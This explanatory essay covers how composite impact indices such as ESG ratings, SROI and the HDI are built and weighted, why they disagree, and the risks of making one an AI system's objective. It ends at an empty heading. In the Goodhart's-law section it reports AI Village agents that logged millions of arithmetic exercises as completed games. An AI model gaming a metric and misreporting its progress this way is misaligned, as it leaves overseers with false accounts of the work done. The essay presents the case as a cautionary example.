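# Disagreement among social-impact indices and what it means for AI systems told to maximise social welfare

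## What a composite impact index is and how an AI system comes to be given one

A composite index is a single score that combines several measured attributes, usually as a weighted average. When the attributes concern social or environmental good, the score is an impact index, which rates how much a company, a charity's programme or a conservation project helps or harms the world. Investors, donors and governments like such scores because they are easier to compare than many separate statistics. But independent assessors often score the same company or project very differently, and people who profit from a high score have an incentive to influence how assessors arrive at it.

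These complaints about statistics are old, but they matter more with AI systems, because many such systems learn or act by optimising a number, and researchers have begun to offer them impact indices for this purpose. The index then becomes a proxy objective, a measurable goal that stands in for what the designers want, and whoever builds it decides, in effect, where the system sends the money it controls.

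### From attributes to a score

The standard manual is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by statisticians at the OECD and the European Commission. It sets out ten steps, but several are checks or concern presentation, and building an index comes down to five. The Handbook's worked example is the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations score of how well countries create and use technology.

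The builder starts by choosing attributes, the aspects that the index will cover. The technology index has four: creating technology, spreading recent innovations, spreading old ones, and human skills. An attribute that the builder leaves out has no effect on the score, however much it matters, and attributes that are hard to measure are the most likely to be left out.

Nobody can observe "human skills" directly, so the builder then picks indicators, which are measured quantities that stand in for the attribute. The two indicators here are the average years of schooling and the share of young people who enrol in science, mathematics and engineering degrees. When data for an indicator are missing, the builder may use a substitute, such as the number of employees who have access to a computer instead of the number who use one.

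Years of schooling and patents per head are measured in different units, so the builder has to put them on a common scale. One popular method subtracts the lowest value from each value and divides by the range, which gives the worst performer 0 and the best performer 1. A single extreme value can then widen the range and push the other scores closer together. The builder can also choose to make each further increase count for less, as the technology index does by taking the logarithm of telephone and electricity figures.

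The fourth step is to give each indicator a weight, which determines how much a one-unit change in the indicator changes the index. Gross domestic product has an unusually firm basis for its weights, because it uses the prices of goods and services. Most social indices have no comparable basis, so their builders use expert panels, opinion polls or statistical patterns in the data, or make all the weights equal.

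Last, the builder combines the weighted scores, usually by adding them up:

I = Σ wᵢxᵢ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here I is the index, n is the number of indicators, and i numbers them from 1 to n. Indicator i has rescaled score xᵢ and weight wᵢ, and Σ means the sum over all the indicators. Builders normally choose weights that add up to 1, which keeps I on the same scale as the scores.

Statisticians have never agreed on whether the last two steps are worth taking. Those in favour think that a single summary figure captures something real and gets the attention of the press and policymakers. Those against would stop at a good set of indicators, because they regard the weights as arbitrary. *Tools for Composite Indicators Building* (Nardo, Saisana and colleagues, 2005), a forerunner of the Handbook, reports that the economist Amartya Sen was an opponent until the UN's Human Development Index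 put his own ideas about welfare into practice. It accepts composite indices as a way to start a discussion, but warns that a builder can use the subjective choices to manipulate the results and that such indices "should never be seen as a goal per se". That advice was written with governments in mind, but giving an AI system an index as its objective directly contradicts it.

### Three indices in use

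An ESG rating is a rating agency's score of a company's environmental, social and governance performance or risk. Fund managers use it to choose shares and to show that a portfolio meets its sustainability rules.

Social return on investment (SROI) is the estimated money value of a programme's social outcomes divided by its cost, so a ratio of 4 means four pounds of estimated social value for each pound spent. Charities use the ratio to make their case to funders, and funders use it to choose between programmes.

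A carbon credit is a tradable certificate showing that a project has avoided or removed one tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. Companies buy credits to set against their own emissions, to meet a legal obligation or support a public climate claim.

Only the ESG rating is a standard composite index. An SROI ratio is similar. Its xs are outcomes such as jobs found or hospital visits avoided, its ws are the prices an analyst assigns to them, and the analyst divides the weighted sum by the cost. A carbon credit is stated as a single quantity, tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, but it also involves weights, because a tonne of methane counts as many tonnes of carbon dioxide. Most of the argument over credits is about measurement rather than weights, especially the counterfactual baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without the project.

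### How the index reaches the machine

The most direct route is a reward function. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, receives a number after each one (the reward), and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Developers can write an impact index straight into the formula for that number. Dispoto, Restelli and Ventre (2026), in *Eliciting ESG Preferences for Reinforcement Learning-Based Portfolio Optimization*, did so with an agent that moves money between large American companies once a day over a trading year of 252 days. In simplified notation its reward is

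R = λ₀S + λ₁E₁ + λ₂E₂ + λ₃E₃

where S is the Sharpe ratio, a standard measure of return relative to risk. Each E is the margin by which the agent's portfolio beats an equally divided portfolio on one agency's ESG ratings, and the λs are weights that add up to 1. This is an index made of indices, since every agency's rating already has weights inside it.

Dispoto and colleagues used three rating agencies because real agencies' ratings correlate poorly with one another. They had to invent the ratings, as commercial rating histories are not freely available. The invented agencies differ only in how much weight they give to environmental, social and governance factors, whereas real agencies also disagree in other ways. The team also thought it unreasonable to expect a fund manager to specify four exact weights. They trained the agent on many random sets of weights, then searched for a suitable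 set by asking which of two portfolios the manager preferred, using language models to simulate the managers. Other researchers have built trading agents that pursue ESG scores alongside profit, and *AI-Powered Sustainable Finance* (2026) reviews several.

Language models now learn from rewards that take the same form as a composite index. A rubric lists criteria for a good answer, such as correctness, completeness and safety. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe the reward as a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion, I = Σ wᵢxᵢ. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) compares this with an alternative in which a judge model reads all the criteria and returns one overall score. Developers then don't have to tune the weights, but they also have no record of the weights the judge applies.

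To build a learned reward model, developers collect human judgements of a system's outputs, train a second model to predict those judgements, and use its predictions as the reward. Shan and Shao call such scores opaque, because it is hard to tell why one answer scored higher than another. If the people who supplied the judgements were thinking about social benefit, the reward model will contain some rate of exchange between, say, health and carbon that nobody chose and nobody can simply look up.

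An index can also shape a system without entering its training. Developers run each new version against a benchmark, a fixed test with a score, and keep the versions that do better. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) describes this practice at companies that run recommender systems, the software that picks what people see in a feed. These companies can use a metric as a training objective, as a test that a change must pass before launch, or as a last adjustment to the ranking. Facebook altered several of its recommenders in 2017 and 2018 to take account of "meaningful social interactions", which Stray and colleagues describe as an explicit proxy for well-being. When they wrote, nobody had published evidence on whether the changes made users better off.

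The loosest route is a written instruction. In the AI Village, a project of AI Digest, a group of language-model agents works on open-ended goals with little supervision. According to AI Digest's *How the AI Village works*, the organisers post the goal in a chat and repeat it in each agent's standing instructions. AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025) and *Reduce global suffering as much as you can!* (2026) record two such goals, each worded as in the title. The message about suffering did not define the word or include a way to measure it. The agents had to settle both for themselves, and they built a website of first-aid guides. An operator who finds this too vague can put an index into the instruction, which gives the agent a formula to maximise.

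### Proposals to make well-being the goal

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also writes technical standards, published IEEE 7010 in May 2020. It is a voluntary recommended practice, and its stated overall intent is a positive outcome of AI for human well-being (IEEE, 2020). The paper *IEEE 7010* (Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues, 2020), written by members of the working group, describes the steps an organisation should follow. The organisation first analyses its system and talks to the people the system may affect. It then draws up a dashboard of indicators, collects data before and after people start using the system, uses the results to improve the system, and repeats the process. The indicators come from twelve domains: affect, community, culture, education, economy, environment, human settlements, health, government, psychological well-being,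 satisfaction with life, and work.

IEEE 7010 covers how to choose and measure attributes but never requires anyone to weight the results or add them up. It therefore gives developers a dashboard to watch but doesn't give an AI system a single number to maximise. The project's founders aimed to go further and set out well-being data that AI systems should include "in their programming and functioning", as quoted by Havrda and Rakova (2020) in *Enhanced well-being assessment as basis for the practical implementation*. Havrda and Rakova also warn that metrics inherently lead to gaming. In *Positive AI*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024) list a mismatch in speed among the open problems, since well-being changes slowly and AI systems optimise quickly. A developer in a hurry will be tempted to use whichever indicator changes fastest.

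A proposal from 2026 does go all the way to a single score. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, want human flourishing to be a primary success criterion for AI. They divide it into physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being, and define total flourishing F as a weighted sum of the six, with weights that add up to 1 and represent society's preferences. From this they derive a "Return on Flourishing", ΔF/C, the change in flourishing divided by the resources spent, which has the same build as an SROI ratio. They also write down an objective for AI systems:

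R = αΠ + βF

Here Π is whatever the system maximises today, such as profit or engagement, and α and β are weights. As AI makes goods abundant, β should approach 1.

Ruan and colleagues say that their measure is not a ready-made reward function, and nobody has calibrated its weights or run a field trial. They would ordinarily require a positive total return, no dimension below an agreed floor, no unacceptable loss for any affected group, a result that holds up under other weights and measures, and no better alternative design before anyone expands an AI system's use. These conditions are sensible, but the equation for R contains none of them, so a developer who copied only the equation would have the unconstrained single objective that Ruan and colleagues warn against.

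### Goodhart's law

The standard objection to all such schemes is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking its purpose once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular form in an essay on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)*, an essay on the blog Unintended Consequences, quotes both versions.

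An indicator can stand in for an attribute because the two have moved together in the past. Once people gain from a higher indicator, they look for the easiest way to raise it, which may leave the attribute unchanged. This still happens in universities, the setting Strathern wrote about. HEPI's *When university metrics backfire* (2026) describes academics who manage their publication portfolios and fit their research topics to what they think journals expect.

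AI agents can do the same within days. While some agents in the AI Village worked on suffering, others had the goal of beating as many games as they could, with credit for impressiveness. According to AI Digest's account, which was written by a language model and may contain errors, several of them ran automated arithmetic exercises and logged each one as a completed game. One agent had logged more than two million when a human pointed out that these exercises were not videogames.

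### Clinic, School and Forest

Goodhart's law is about the measures, the xs in the formula, but the weights, the ws, can cause trouble even when every x is accurate. Suppose an AI agent has one budget and three programmes to choose from, and is told to fund the one with the highest index. Assessors have scored each programme from 0 to 10 on health, education and carbon, and nobody disputes the scores.

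| Programme | Health | Education | Carbon | Index, equal weights | Index, health at 0.4 | Index, education at 0.4 | Index, carbon at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 9 | 3 | 1 | 4.33 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| School | 3 | 8 | 2 | 4.33 | 4.2 | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| Forest | 2 | 2 | 9 | 4.33 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.8 |

Each programme's scores add up to 13, so with equal weights of one third, all three get an index value of 4.33. The index gives the agent no reason to prefer any of them, even though a clinic and a forest do different things. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) points out that rubric rewards have the same property, since answers that meet different criteria can earn identical totals.

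If one weight rises to 0.4 and the other two are set at 0.3, every programme gets 0.3 × 13 = 3.9, plus a tenth of its score on the attribute with the larger weight. Clinic wins with 4.8 if that attribute is health, School with 4.7 if it is education, and Forest with 4.8 if it is carbon. The exact tie is artificial, and changing the winner among real programmes may take a larger shift in the weights.

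The rule for combining the scores can also determine which project the agent funds. The Flourishing AI Benchmark, a test of language models that Ruan and colleagues cite in support of their approach, uses a geometric mean so that a strong result in one area cannot hide a weak one elsewhere. For three equally weighted scores, this is the cube root of their product. Clinic then gets 3.00, Forest 3.30 and School 3.63, so the agent funds the school.

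## What a weight does inside an index

When an index is a plain weighted sum, the ratio of two weights sets the exchange rate between their indicators. A loss of wᵢ/wⱼ points on indicator j exactly cancels a gain of one point on indicator i. If health has a weight of 0.4 and carbon a weight of 0.3, an agent that maximises the index will give up as much as 1.33 points of carbon for one point of health. Most readers, however, take the 0.4 to mean that health is 40% of what matters.

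Builders often ask how important each indicator is, then use the answers as exchange rates between indicators. In "budget allocation", for example, each expert divides 100 tokens among the indicators, giving more to those that matter more, and the builder turns the shares into weights. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, regard this as a mistake, because the weights in a weighted sum only fix how much of one indicator makes up for a loss of another. How much an indicator affects who comes top also depends on the data.

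### The scale is part of the price

People value index points only for the outcomes they represent, such as tonnes of carbon kept out of the air or children in school. How many tonnes a point represents depends on how the index's builder set the scale.

Take Clinic, School and Forest again, with equal weights. Suppose 10 carbon points stand for 10,000 tonnes, so one health point trades for one carbon point, or 1,000 tonnes. The assessors then hear of a much bigger forestry project abroad and extend the carbon scale to fit it. Now 10 points stand for 20,000 tonnes, so every carbon score halves.

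| Programme | Health | Education | Carbon, old scale | Carbon, new scale | Index, old scale | Index, new scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 4.33 | 4.17 |
| School | 3 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 4.33 | 4.00 |
| Forest | 2 | 2 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.33 | 2.83 |

The weights are still one third each and the programmes are unchanged, but a health point now counts as much as 2,000 tonnes of carbon. Clinic wins what was a three-way tie, and Forest comes a distant last.

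In real units, the exchange rate is (wᵢ/rᵢ) ÷ (wⱼ/rⱼ), where rᵢ is the range of indicator i's scale in real units. A builder who announces the weights but leaves the ranges in an appendix has announced only half of what readers need to calculate the exchange rates. If the scale runs from the worst performer to the best, as it often does, a single new entrant can change the exchange rates without anyone deciding to change them.

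### Declared and actual importance

To find out how important an indicator really is, Paruolo and colleagues use a statistic that Karl Pearson introduced in 1905 as the correlation ratio. They call it the indicator's main effect. It starts from the variance of the index, a measure of how widely the scores of the countries or universities differ, and gives the share of that variance that would disappear, on average, if one could hold the indicator fixed:

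Sᵢ = Var(E[I | xᵢ]) ÷ Var(I)

Here E[I | xᵢ] is the average index score among countries with a given value of xᵢ. The result lies between 0 and 1. If the relation between the indicator and the index is linear, the result equals the square of their correlation.

Paruolo and colleagues give the example of a university dean who wants publications, teaching and administrative work to count equally, and so averages the three. If publications vary far more between staff than the other two do (a variance of 7 against 1), their main effect is 0.78, while teaching and administration have main effects of 0.016 each. The dean can fix that by rescaling all three to the same variance. But if teaching and administration are correlated at 0.7, each has a main effect of 0.66 even after rescaling, against 0.23 for publications. A researcher could then fairly complain that teaching counts almost three times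 as much as research in an index with equal weights.

They then tested six published indices. For each index, the table shows the two components with the widest gap. The gap, given in the last column, is the difference between the ratio of their weights and the ratio of their main effects, so 0 would mean the declared importance was accurate.

| Index | Components | Weights | Main effects | Gap |
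|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainable Society Index | Sustainable use of resources; sustainable world | 2/7; 2/7 | 0.64; 0.06 | 0.91 |
| Human Development Index, 2009 | Income; school enrolment | 1/3; 1/9 | 0.84; 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Times Higher Education university ranking, 2008 | Survey of academics; survey of employers | 0.40; 0.10 | 0.81; 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Shanghai university ranking, 2008 | Articles in *Nature* and *Science*; performance per staff member | 0.20; 0.10 | 0.88; 0.76 | 0.36 |
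| Index of African Governance, 2008 | Rule of law; human development | 0.20; 0.20 | 0.76; 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Human Development Index, 2010 | Income; life expectancy | 1/3; 1/3 | 0.90; 0.84 | 0.07 |

In the Sustainable Society Index, two components with identical weights differ tenfold in their effect. Some components are negatively correlated, so a country that does well on one tends to do badly on another, and the differences cancel out in the total. In the 2009 Human Development Index, by contrast, the four indicators correlate so strongly with one another (0.70 to 0.81) that each ranks countries in roughly the same order, and Paruolo and colleagues describe the weights as "little more than cosmetic".

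Choosing better weights may not help. In an index of two indicators, standardised to the same variance and correlated at 0.8, the builder could give the first indicator all the weight. The second would still have a main effect of 0.8², or 0.64, because it tends to rise and fall with the first. A builder who wants the second to be a third as important as the first therefore can't achieve this with any weight of zero or more. The second would need a negative weight, which would mean marking countries down for doing well on it.

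For the five indices that use a weighted sum, Paruolo and colleagues worked backwards from the declared importance of each component to the weights that would produce it. Each index has only one such set of weights, and in four of the five it includes negative numbers. The exception is the Sustainable Society Index, whose two equally important components would need weights of 0.16 and 0.41.

Main effects describe a particular group of countries as they are, so they are a good guide to which countries will rank highest. They are a poorer guide to what an AI agent will do with a budget, because the agent can pay for school places without raising incomes, however closely the two have been correlated so far. The weights in the 2009 Human Development Index would affect such an agent's choices, since a given step up the income scale would raise the index three times as much as the same step up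 the enrolment scale.

### The price of a year of life

The Human Development Index (HDI) of the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) combines life expectancy, education and income per person. According to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026), the world's score rose by only 0.001 in 2025, about a fifth of the typical yearly gain before 2020. What that change means depends on how the index weighs years of life, years of school and dollars against one another.

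UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) explain how the HDI combines scores for health, education and income. The health score places life expectancy on a scale from 20 to 85 years. The income scale runs from $100 to $75,000 a year, adjusted for purchasing power. It uses the logarithm of income, on the grounds that each further dollar does less to expand what people can do. The HDI is the geometric mean of the three scores. Benin, with 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income, gets 0.515.

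Until 2010 UNDP used the plain average, which would give Benin 0.525. UNDP made the change so that a good score in one dimension would no longer fully make up for a bad score in another. The change also altered how large a gain in one dimension is needed to offset a given loss in another, although the difference in Benin's score looks harmless.

Martin Ravallion, who then ran development research at the World Bank, calculated how much extra income per person would make up for one year less of life expectancy and leave the HDI where it was. For small changes, the formulas for the HDI imply these prices:

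Plain average: P = Y × ln(Ymax/Ymin) ÷ (Lmax − Lmin)

Geometric mean: P = Y × ln(Y/Ymin) ÷ (L − Lmin)

P is the price of a year of life, Y is income per person and L is life expectancy. The subscripts mark the top and bottom of each scale. Under the plain average, the price is a fixed multiple of income. Under the geometric mean, it also depends on how far the country is above the bottom of each scale.

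*Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2011) puts the price of a year of life expectancy under the new rule at $0.51 in Zimbabwe, $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The highest price was more than 17,000 times the lowest, although the richest country's average income was only 460 times the poorest's. If a policy had shortened life expectancy in Zimbabwe by a year and raised each person's income by 52 cents a year, Zimbabwe's HDI would have risen. *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2012) found the opposite problem with extra schooling, which the index valued at many times its economic return.

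The fifty cents came largely from the choice of scale. Zimbabwe's recorded income was $176 per person and UNDP had set the bottom of the income scale at $163, as Anand (2018) notes in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, so ln(Y/Ymin) was only about 0.08. On the same scales, an extra year of life expectancy would have been worth about $18 under the plain average. If UNDP had set the bottom at $100, where it is now, the year would have been worth nearly $4 under the geometric mean, while its value under the plain average would have changed by only a dollar or so.

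The range of prices has since narrowed. Putting the 2023 data from UNDP's *Human Development Index and its components* (2025) into the formula gives prices of about $35 in South Sudan, $290 in Zimbabwe and $8,200 in the United States. But in nine countries, including Norway and Qatar, income is now above the $75,000 ceiling. Further income adds nothing to their HDI, so no sum of money can make up for even a small loss of life expectancy.

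### The case for the geometric mean

The development blog Aid Watch, in *The First Law of Development Stats* (2010), told Zimbabweans that "UNDP thinks your lives are worth 50 cents." Francisco Rodríguez, then head of research at UNDP's Human Development Report Office, replied in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa* that the value of a year of life is not the value of a whole life, and that the HDI measures capabilities rather than welfare. Capabilities are the conditions that allow people to pursue lives they find worthwhile. Extra income adds almost nothing to them in a rich country, so a year of life there looks very expensive when priced in dollars.

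Rodríguez also defended the geometric mean itself, arguing that a country that has just been through an HIV epidemic ought to care more about health than it did before, whereas a plain average gives a health improvement the same value however bad health has become. *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (Ravallion, 2010) replies that this is an argument about trade-offs too, because someone who objects to perfect substitution between health and income is objecting to a set of exchange rates, and can't then call it a mistake to calculate them.

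Ravallion seems right about that. Rodríguez gives a reason for a low price in a very poor country, where income is very scarce, but his reason doesn't explain why the price should be fifty cents. Ravallion's preferred alternative is an index devised by the economist Satya Chakravarty. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but produce less sensible rankings.

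Sudhir Anand, an economist who had worked with Amartya Sen on the ideas behind the index, wants UNDP to drop the geometric mean and go back to the plain average. Measured in HDI points rather than dollars, an extra year of life expectancy counts the same in every country under the plain average. Under the geometric mean, it counts for less where people are poor and have had little schooling, and Anand thinks this violates the principle that everyone has an equal claim to life.

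Fleurbaey (2018), in *On Human Development Indicators*, disagrees. He argues that an extra year of life is better for someone who is healthy, educated and not poor, and that a measure of how well a country is doing should reflect that. Extra weight for the worst off belongs in a later step, when someone combines the national scores into a judgement about the world. The geometric mean would put poor countries at a disadvantage only if the goal were to maximise the unweighted sum of national HDIs, which Fleurbaey calls "a very unappealing objective".

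It is also the objective an operator might well give an AI agent. On the 2023 figures, one more year of life expectancy adds about 0.0052 to the United States' HDI and 0.0034 to South Sudan's. If the two gains cost the same, an agent maximising the sum would lengthen American lives rather than South Sudanese ones. Fleurbaey's defence works for an index that describes countries, but it relies on a further step that UNDP does not publish and an operator could easily leave out.

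### How far a good score can make up for a bad one

Fleurbaey treats the old and new HDI as two members of one family of averages. For three equally weighted scores, the family is

I = [(x₁ᵃ + x₂ᵃ + x₃ᵃ) ÷ 3]^(1/a), with a = 1 − 1/σ

The number σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily a gain on one attribute makes up for a loss on another. As σ grows without limit, the formula becomes the plain average. As it approaches 1 the formula becomes the geometric mean, and as it approaches 0 only the lowest score counts. Here is what happens to the three programmes:

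| Rule | Clinic | School | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.33 |
| σ = 2 | 3.65 | 3.97 | 3.77 |
| Geometric mean | 3.00 | 3.63 | 3.30 |
| Lowest score only | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Any σ between the plain average and the geometric mean breaks the tie, and it lowers Clinic's score most because Clinic has only one point on carbon. The exchange rate between attributes also begins to differ between programmes. With equal weights and a geometric mean, a small gain on one attribute is worth more when the programme's score on that attribute is lower. For Clinic, with 9 on health and 1 on carbon, a carbon point is worth nine health points at the margin. For Forest, with 2 on health and 9 on carbon, it is worth less than a quarter of a health point. An agent with money to improve an existing programme would therefore cut the clinic's emissions long before paying for more doctors.

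Zeros make this worse. Anand takes a country that scores 0.5 on health, 0.4 on education and 0 on income, and raises health to 0.8. The plain average rises from 0.3 to 0.4, while the geometric mean stays at 0. Fleurbaey accepts this for the HDI if the bottom of each scale marks a catastrophe, since schooling is of little use to people who barely live. That condition can fail for projects, since a clinic that avoids no carbon emissions is just an ordinary clinic, but a geometric mean would give it the same zero as a programme that did nothing.

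A non-compensatory rule allows no trading between attributes. Paruolo and colleagues suggest that index builders consider one based on the Marquis de Condorcet's voting method, which Giuseppe Munda has adapted for composite indicators. The rule compares the programmes two at a time, and the programme that scores higher on an attribute receives that attribute's weight as votes. School scores higher than Clinic on education and carbon, and higher than Forest on health and education, so it comes first with equal weights. It still comes first with any of the three weights at 0.4. It would lose only if health or carbon held at least half of the total weight.

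Here a weight does express importance, because it is a number of votes. Stretching the carbon scale makes no difference either, because the scores stay in the same order. But the size of a lead doesn't count. Forest's 9 to 2 lead over School on carbon counts for no more than School's 3 to 2 lead over Forest on health. With other scores, the votes can also form a cycle in which each programme beats one rival and loses to another, and the builder then needs a further rule to settle the order. And since the method produces only a ranking, an agent dividing a budget between programmes learns which one is best but not by how much.

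### Where weights come from

Index builders usually choose equal weights when they can't agree on any others. The effect of equal weights depends on how the builder has divided up the subject, so they are less neutral than they look. If the assessors add a second carbon indicator to the running example, and each programme gets the same score on it as on the first, equal weights of one quarter give carbon half of the index. Forest's score rises to 5.5, against 3.75 for School and 3.5 for Clinic. UNDP avoids this in the HDI by averaging its two schooling measures first, so that education as a whole gets one third. Giving health, education and income a third each is still a value judgement.

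Expert panels bring knowledge, and the token method makes their opinions easy to collect. But it treats an expert's sense of importance as a rate of exchange. An expert who puts 40 tokens on health and 30 on carbon has probably not considered that each carbon point represents 1,000 tonnes, and would have no reason to move any tokens if that scale changed. Yet the index would need different weights to keep the same trade-off. In another method, the analytic hierarchy process, experts compare attributes in pairs, and the weights are calculated from their answers. Each comparison is easier to make, but it is still a judgement about importance.

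Public surveys have a better claim to legitimacy when the index will guide public spending. They have the same difficulty with scales. Someone who tells a pollster that climate change matters most has not said how many school places they would give up to avoid a tonne of carbon emissions. Using surveys also means assuming that the views of people who disagree can be averaged. Index builders must also decide whom to ask, and the sample may leave out people who will live with the results.

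Statistical methods appear to remove human judgement from the choice of weights. Principal component analysis finds the combination of indicators that varies most across countries, and so gives large weights to indicators that move together. This is useful for summarising data, but using it to set weights means assuming that the indicators that vary together are the ones that matter. An indicator on which all countries do equally badly would get almost no weight. The OECD's index of product market regulation used this method before moving to a simpler weighted sum. Data envelopment analysis gives each country the weights most favourable to it. Saisana, Saltelli and colleagues (2006) see it as a way to avoid subjective weights and dependence on scales, though they accept that other subjective decisions remain.

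A builder who wants exchange rates could ask people directly how many tonnes of carbon they would give up to keep one more child in school for a year, but few people have an answer ready. Choosing between two concrete options is easier, and Dispoto and colleagues used such choices to look for their simulated fund managers' weights. The builder can then work out the exchange rate the choices imply and show it to the people who made them, who may well want to change their minds.

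## Why rating agencies score the same company differently

Changing the weights can change which programme ranks first even when everyone accepts the scores, but weights may not be why real indices disagree. Researchers can test this directly with ESG ratings, because several agencies rate the same large companies and some have shared the data behind their ratings. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared six agencies and attributed 56% of the disagreement to measurement, 38% to scope and only 6% to weights.

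If those figures are right, a developer who focuses on an agency's weights is addressing the smallest source of disagreement. Dispoto and colleagues, for example, trained their trading agent on three invented agencies that differed only in their weights. But the 6% figure for weights depends on how one classifies the differences, and it is much larger under some reasonable classifications.

### How much six agencies disagree

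Berg and colleagues compared the ratings of 924 companies that KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI all rated in 2014. They rescaled each agency's ratings to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Correlations across the 15 pairs of agencies range from 0.38 to 0.71, with an average of 0.54. The agencies agree most on the environment (0.53 on average), less on social matters (0.42) and least on governance (0.30). Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among all six agencies at once, is 0.55, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for drawing even tentative conclusions.

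Credit ratings from different agencies, by contrast, have a correlation of about 0.99, which Berg and colleagues calculated from older data by converting letter grades to whole numbers. Creditworthiness has a fairly clear definition, the probability of default, and credit agencies start from accounts that follow mature standards. ESG performance has no agreed definition, and companies have wide discretion over what they report. Companies also pay for their own credit ratings and can look for a lenient agency, whereas investors pay for ESG ratings, so Berg and colleagues rule out ratings shopping as a cause of the disagreement.

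If ratings follow a bell curve and two agencies' scores have a correlation of 0.54, only about 35% of the companies in one agency's top tenth will also be in the other's. At a correlation of 0.99, the overlap would be about 90%. An AI agent told to buy the best-rated tenth of the market would therefore hold a mostly different portfolio if its operator had bought the ratings from the other agency.

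The choice of agency can also affect which companies look like greenwashers, meaning companies that claim to be greener than they are. Suppose a fund screens for greenwashers by scoring each company's claims and subtracting an agency's rating, both in standard deviations. Some companies that score +1.5 with Sustainalytics, enough for its top tenth, score below zero with other agencies. If such a company's claims also score +1.5, the gap is zero with the Sustainalytics rating and more than 1.5 with one of the lower ratings. The fund would clear the company using the Sustainalytics rating and flag it using the lower one, even though the company's claims and conduct are the same.

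### Dividing up a disagreement

To find out where the differences come from, Berg and colleagues first had to make the ratings comparable. The agencies use from 38 indicators (Moody's ESG) to 282 (Refinitiv), and arrange them in incompatible ways. The researchers sorted all 709 indicators by the attribute each is meant to measure, and created a category whenever at least two agencies had an indicator for the same attribute. This produced 64 categories, such as water, child labour and lobbying. Only ten categories have indicators from all six agencies. Three of the six have no indicator for taxes, and 94 indicators have no counterpart at any other agency.

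Berg and colleagues scored each company in each category by averaging the agency's indicators for that category. They then estimated the agency's weights by finding the weighted sum of category scores that best reproduced its ratings, with no negative weights allowed. These formulas account for between 79% (MSCI) and 99% (KLD) of the variation in the ratings. KLD's near-perfect fit is expected, because KLD doesn't publish an overall rating and the researchers built one as most academic studies do, by counting a company's strengths and subtracting its weaknesses.

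Here is how the decomposition works for one invented mining company and two invented agencies, with scores in standard deviations.

| Category | A's score | A's weight | B's score | B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Worker safety | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Lobbying | 0.5 | 0.2 | not covered | – |
| Tax | not covered | – | −1.0 | 0.2 |

Agency A's rating is 0.9 and agency B's is 0.15, which leaves a gap of 0.75 to explain.

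Scope divergence comes from the categories that only one agency covers. Lobbying raises A's rating by 0.1 and tax lowers B's by 0.2, so scope accounts for 0.3 of the gap.

To isolate measurement divergence, the researchers give both agencies the same weights on the categories they share, so any difference must come from the scores. They estimate these weights from both agencies' ratings combined. Suppose the weights for emissions and safety are both 0.4. The agencies agree about safety and are 1.5 apart on emissions, so measurement divergence is 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6.

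Weight divergence is the remainder, 0.75 − 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.15. It is negative because B gives more weight to safety, where the company does well, and less to emissions, where B scores it low. B's weights therefore bring its rating closer to A's.

In symbols, with w* for the common weights, the three parts are:

Scope: Σ wᴬxᴬ (only A covers) − Σ wᴮxᴮ (only B covers)

Measurement: Σ w*(xᴬ − xᴮ) (both cover)

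Weight: Σ [(wᴬ − w*)xᴬ − (wᴮ − w*)xᴮ] (both cover)

Repeating this for all 924 companies shows how much each part contributes to the variance of the gap. The share of a part is its covariance with the whole gap, divided by the gap's variance. The shares add up to 100%, and a part that tends to offset the others can have a negative share. These are some of the results:

| Pair of agencies | Scope | Measurement | Weight |
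|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's ESG and Refinitiv | 19% | 79% | 2% |
| Sustainalytics and Refinitiv | 12% | 66% | 22% |
| Moody's ESG and S&P Global | 41% | 56% | 3% |
| KLD and MSCI | 81% | 17% | 3% |
| S&P Global and MSCI | 59% | 52% | −10% |
| Average of all 15 pairs | 38% | 56% | 6% |

The reasons for disagreement vary between pairs of agencies. MSCI had owned KLD since 2010, so their ratings probably drew on similar data, and measurement contributes little to the gap between them. Sustainalytics and Refinitiv both cover most of the categories, so differences in scope can explain less of their disagreement and differences in weight can explain more. Moody's ESG and Refinitiv disagree about which companies are good even though they seem to define a good company in much the same way.

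Measurement was also the largest source of disagreement when Berg and colleagues repeated the analysis with 2017 data and without KLD. The 924 companies aren't a random sample, however. Companies that all six agencies rate tend to have higher ratings than the rest, so each source's share of the disagreement may be different for smaller or worse-performing firms.

### Plain facts and general impressions

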